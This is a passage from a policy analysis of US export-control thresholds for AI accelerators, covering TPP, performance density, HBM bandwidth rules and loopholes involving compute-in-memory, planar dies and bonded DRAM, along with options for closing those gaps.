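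Houmo has not published how many unshared bits each bFP16 number has. AMD's laptop chips use a format with nearly the same name, in which each number has 8 bits and each group of eight numbers shares another 8, for an average of 9 bits per number. The M50's format may be longer, because the chip is slower in bFP16 than in INT8. If the chip feeds in each number one bit at a time, as in the earlier example of an SRAM array, the drop from 160 TOPS in INT8 to 100 in bFP16 would correspond to about 13 steps instead of 8. A standard 16-bit floating-point number has 12 bits without its exponent, which would fit if the chip spent the remaining time aligning the numbers.

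| Bits counted per number | TPP in bFP16 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 800 |
| 9 | 900 |
| 12 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 1,600 |

The rule uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication, which favours one of the shorter lengths for this format. The M50's official TPP would then be 1,280, based on its INT8 speed. A cautious exporter might still use 16 bits, since that is the number in the format's name.

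The answer hardly matters for now, because Houmo sells the M50 for laptops, robots and office boxes, and such chips are exempt up to a TPP of 4,800. It would matter if Houmo began marketing the chip for data centres. At a TPP of 1,600, any die smaller than 270 square millimetres would have a performance density above 5.92, and a ten-watt laptop chip is very likely smaller than that. The change in marketing alone would then move the M50 from no control to the upper tier.

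BIS calculates TPP for each integrated circuit, so Houmo's card with four M50s is also exempt, even though its combined TPP is at least 5,120. Since the M50 is below the thresholds, BIS's guidance on Chinese chips doesn't apply to it. Deepshard, the company outside China that plans to launch an M50 product in early 2027, therefore doesn't face the risk that a foreign buyer of DF1000s would.

### Whether an analog array is a "digital processing unit"

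3A090 covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units". A flash array that multiplies with voltages and currents is not digital, so a manufacturer could argue that an analog chip is outside the rule no matter how fast it is.

The rest of the text makes this argument weak. BIS lists "in-memory processors" among its examples. Every practical analog chip also has some digital circuits, if only a small controller, and that may be enough to meet the opening condition. The formula then adds up the TPP of "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". On this reading, a small digital controller would bring the whole analog array under the rule. A lawyer could reply that "processing units" in the formula must mean the digital units mentioned at the start, but BIS could settle the question by deleting "digital" from the opening condition.

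US regulators have little reason to hurry to clarify the wording for analog chips, because the fastest one considered here would have to be about eleven times as fast to reach a TPP of 1,600. With 8-bit numbers, that threshold requires 200 TOPS. Witinmem's WTM-8 series would reach 15 to 18 TOPS under the earlier estimate, a TPP of at most 144. The 3D NAND design that researchers at YMTC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences simulated has a TPP of about 37, even at its misleading peak speed.

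### Silicon that the density formula leaves out

Older processes such as 28nm and 40nm use planar transistors. The performance density formula excludes the area of planar dies, so it divides by zero if every logic die in a chip is planar.

BIS probably left out planar silicon because designers could otherwise lower a fast chip's performance density, without slowing it down, by adding a large, cheap die made on an old process. In its 2023 answers, BIS confirms that exporters should exclude the area of planar chiplets (small dies that share a package) and HBM, but must include SRAM on a logic die and every layer of a stack of logic. The area of a digital compute-in-memory array therefore counts in full if its process is non-planar.

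The answers don't cover a chip that has only planar logic. Its density might be infinite in strict mathematical terms, but a lawyer would probably say it has none. The only limit would then be a TPP of 4,800, so an unrestricted planar data-centre chip could reach just under 300 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, twice the H20's arithmetic speed.

Such a chip would be big. Nvidia's V100, made on 12nm, has a TPP of about 2.5 per square millimetre. A similar design on 28nm might reach half that, so it would need nearly five dies of the largest printable size to approach 4,800. Compute-in-memory could reduce the area, but nobody has announced a planar chip that fast. The foundry rule doesn't cover planar chips, so a Chinese startup could have one made in Taiwan with fewer questions than it would face at 14nm.

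Combining planar and non-planar dies in one package can inflate its performance density. Suppose a package contains planar dies with a total TPP of 2,000 and a non-planar die of 50 square millimetres that only handles communication. The formula includes all of the arithmetic but only the non-planar die's area, which gives a density of 40, twice the H200's. Without the non-planar die, the same package might be exempt.

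### When bonded DRAM counts as HBM

Memory has a test of its own. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) introduced the HBM control that December, it chose a measure based on bandwidth and area:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in mm²

The rule treats any memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre as HBM, whether or not it follows the industry standard of that name. An HBM stack in an H200 delivers about 800 gigabytes a second from roughly 115 square millimetres, a density of about 7. Ordinary graphics memory is well below 1. Alibaba's bonded DRAM, at about 2.3, would count as HBM if the measure applies to it.

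The HBM rule doesn't apply to a finished chip such as the DF1000. BIS excludes packages that contain both memory and logic if their main function is processing. BIS made this exclusion for accelerators like the H200, but it also fits a processor with DRAM bonded on top. If a company instead bonded DRAM to a simple control die and sold the result as memory, the rule would apply.

DRAM wafers sold before bonding, such as those UniIC has bought from PSMC in Taiwan, are harder to classify. The definition includes DRAM chips "regardless of whether they conform" to the HBM standard, which suggests that BIS wanted to cover substitutes under other names. But the formula uses the area of a package or stack, and a bare wafer is neither. A wafer also has no bandwidth until it is connected to logic.

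If BIS decided that such wafers count, PSMC could need a licence to sell them to China, as Samsung does for HBM. That would hurt UniIC and startups with similar supply chains, but not those that buy from CXMT. BIS could make the change by publishing an answer to a question, without writing a new rule.

A designer could also stay just under the limit. At exactly 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, DRAM on an 800-square-millimetre die supplies 1.6 terabytes a second, and four such dies supply 6.4, which is the DF1000's advertised bandwidth. The match may well be a coincidence, since the number and size of the dies are estimates. Even so, bonded DRAM could supply more bandwidth than an H200 has without exceeding the HBM threshold.

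### High bandwidth with little arithmetic

TPP does not include memory bandwidth. The H20 has 1.7 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each point of TPP, compared with 0.8 for the DF1000 and 0.3 for the H200. The thresholds therefore let through the H20, which was nearly as good as the H200 for decode. The licence requirement that halted H20 sales in April 2025 covered bandwidth, but BIS addressed it to Nvidia and did not add bandwidth to 3A090.

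Stacked memory makes this gap more important, because a designer can combine high bandwidth with the slow logic of an old process. Suppose the DF1000 does contain four dies of 800 square millimetres, and Dongfang Suanxin sells each of them in its own package:

| | One package with four dies | Each of four separate packages |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 520 TFLOPS | 130 TFLOPS |
| TPP | 8,320 | 2,080 |
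| Performance density | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.4 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Position under 3A090 | Upper tier | Below every threshold |

Each separate chip would have a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2, so neither tier would include it. Four of them on one card would match the DF1000's total speed and bandwidth. The chips would exchange data more slowly, because links between packages are slower than links inside one, and the system would need more engineering. But BIS would no longer presume a violation on the basis of 3A090, and a cloud company in the Gulf could buy the card with much less legal risk. Rules on supercomputers and blacklisted companies could still apply.

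Performance density is meant to prevent this sort of division, and it works for chips on advanced processes. If Nvidia cut an H200 into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of almost 2,000 but still a density of 19.4, so all eight would remain in the upper tier. The measure is based on the assumption that a chip worth controlling packs a lot of arithmetic into each square millimetre, which isn't true of a 14nm chip that gets much of its value from stacked DRAM.

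The rule on remote computing has the same gap. BIS set the rule's threshold for data centres at a total of 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster.

| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 758 | 3,600 TB/s |
| DF1000 | 1,442 | 9,200 TB/s |

A data centre just under the limit could therefore have two and a half times as much bandwidth if it used chips with the DF1000's proportions. H20s might not count at all, because the rule covers chips in 3A090, which does not include the H20. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centres as key issues.

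### The bandwidth limit of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published a general bandwidth criterion for AI chips when it relaxed its policy on the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | DRAM bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits? |
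|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| DF1000 | 8,320 | 6,400 | Yes |
| DF2000 (planned) | 16,000 | 15,000 | No, because of bandwidth |
| Nvidia B200 | About 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the limits slightly above the MI325X's specifications. The DF1000 comes within 100 gigabytes a second, or 1.5 per cent, of the bandwidth limit. This is probably a coincidence, because Dongfang Suanxin would gain nothing from staying under the limit. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026 and that the exporter ships from there. A Chinese chip made in China meets neither condition, and one made in Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial. The design was also probably close to final when BIS published the rule, six months before the launch.

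If an American company had designed the DF1000 and sold it in the US, BIS would have considered an application to export it to China. It would have refused an application for the DF2000 because of the chip's bandwidth, even though the DF2000 is meant to have almost the same TPP as the H200.

BIS's definition of DRAM bandwidth covers DRAM inside and outside the chip's package, "however those circuits are accessed", so a designer can't avoid the limit by bonding the memory to the processor. The main exception is DRAM that the chip reaches through its links to other chips, if the exporter already counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

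Bandwidth from SRAM and flash doesn't count toward the limit. The latest version of Nvidia's LPU reads 150 terabytes a second from SRAM, 23 times the limit, and none of it would count. Sandisk and SK Hynix are developing stacks of flash for AI processors, which would also be exempt. The definition suits a rule about the H200 and the MI325X, which depend on DRAM, but it would leave a serious gap if BIS applied it to every AI chip.

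### Adding bandwidth to the thresholds

The smallest change would be to add a bandwidth limit to 3A090 alongside TPP. BIS has already moved in this direction twice, with the requirement it sent Nvidia in 2025 and the 2026 review policy. A limit of 4,000 gigabytes a second for data-centre chips would cover the H20, the H200 and the DF1000. It would not cover Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which has a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second, but that chip's TPP of about 8,000 already puts it in the upper tier.

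Designers could get around such a limit by dividing their chips, as they can with TPP. The four-package version of the DF1000 would have only 1,600 gigabytes a second in each package. BIS could respond with a limit on bandwidth per square millimetre, similar to the one for HBM, or with a lower limit on the total. A much lower total limit would affect ordinary products such as Apple's M5 Max, a laptop chip that reads about 614 gigabytes a second, so BIS would need to keep the exemption for chips outside data centres.

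Memory bandwidth is hard to define for compute-in-memory chips. It measures how fast weights travel from memory to the arithmetic circuits, but in these chips the SRAM array does the arithmetic where the weights are stored. At full speed, the M50 performs 80 trillion 8-bit multiplications a second. A conventional chip that fetched a new weight for each one would need 80 terabytes a second, over 500 times the M50's actual DRAM bandwidth. If BIS counted this as memory bandwidth, the M50, a ten-watt laptop chip, would look more powerful than an H200. Counting only memory large enough to hold a useful model would be more sensible, but BIS would have to set a minimum capacity. It already requires applicants for the H200 policy to report the package's DRAM capacity.

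### Measuring real workloads

Another option is to run a standard set of AI models on each chip and control the chips that exceed a certain speed. The startups' own claims support this option. Wei Shaojun argues that a reconfigurable chip uses more of its peak speed than a GPU does, and Houmo argues that its arrays save the energy of moving data. If either is right, TPP understates what the chip can do. The test would detect these gains on any architecture, including a flash chip with no DRAM.

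BIS already requires the American laboratories that test H200 shipments to China to confirm the chips' TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratories could also measure how fast a chip runs a language model.

The difficulty is choosing the test. By the earlier estimates, a DF1000 would be a third faster than an H200 when serving one user but only about half as fast when serving a hundred. The result would also depend on prompt length and model compression. BIS would have to choose a few cases, and manufacturers would then design chips to perform badly in those cases and well in others. A company could also supply slow software for the test and release a faster version after exporting the chips.

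A test of measured performance also comes too late to guide a factory, which must decide whether to accept an order before the chip exists. BIS found in 2025 that factories struggle to judge even a chip's theoretical speed from its design files. Predicting how well unfinished software will run on the chip would be much harder. Measured performance could be a useful second check on American exports, but it is a poor replacement for TPP.

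### Controlling wafers and tools

The third approach is to focus less on the finished chip and control what a company needs to make it. BIS took this approach to foreign factories in the foundry rule. The manufacturer knows its own process, so it can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the process's transistor density. This estimate doesn't depend on what the customer claims, or on whether the chip does its arithmetic in a GPU core, an SRAM array or a reconfigurable grid.

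For chips made in China, restricting manufacturing equipment is also the only approach with much practical effect. A shortage of etching or bonding machines might stop a Chinese factory from bonding DRAM to 14nm logic, but no definition of TPP or bandwidth would.

But such controls also catch many harmless products. Phone processors and car chips use the same processes as accelerators, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed lists of approved designers and packaging companies. Those lists have been slow to take effect. In April 2026, BIS (2026) postponed the deadline for designers from Taiwan and allied countries to start applying for approval, days before it was due.

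Controls on tools have a similar problem. Factories also use hybrid bonding tools to make camera sensors and flash memory, so Austria and the Netherlands would have to agree to restrict a growing business. China already owns much of the equipment it needs for 14nm. New restrictions could slow the growth of its 14nm capacity and make repairs harder, but the existing machines would keep running for years.

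These approaches can be combined because they apply to different transactions. A bandwidth limit would determine which American chips China may buy and which Chinese chips foreigners can safely use. Wafer rules govern what TSMC and Samsung may make for a Chinese designer. If the US wants to limit the number of DF1000s in Chinese data centres, only the controls on tools and foreign DRAM wafers would make much difference.
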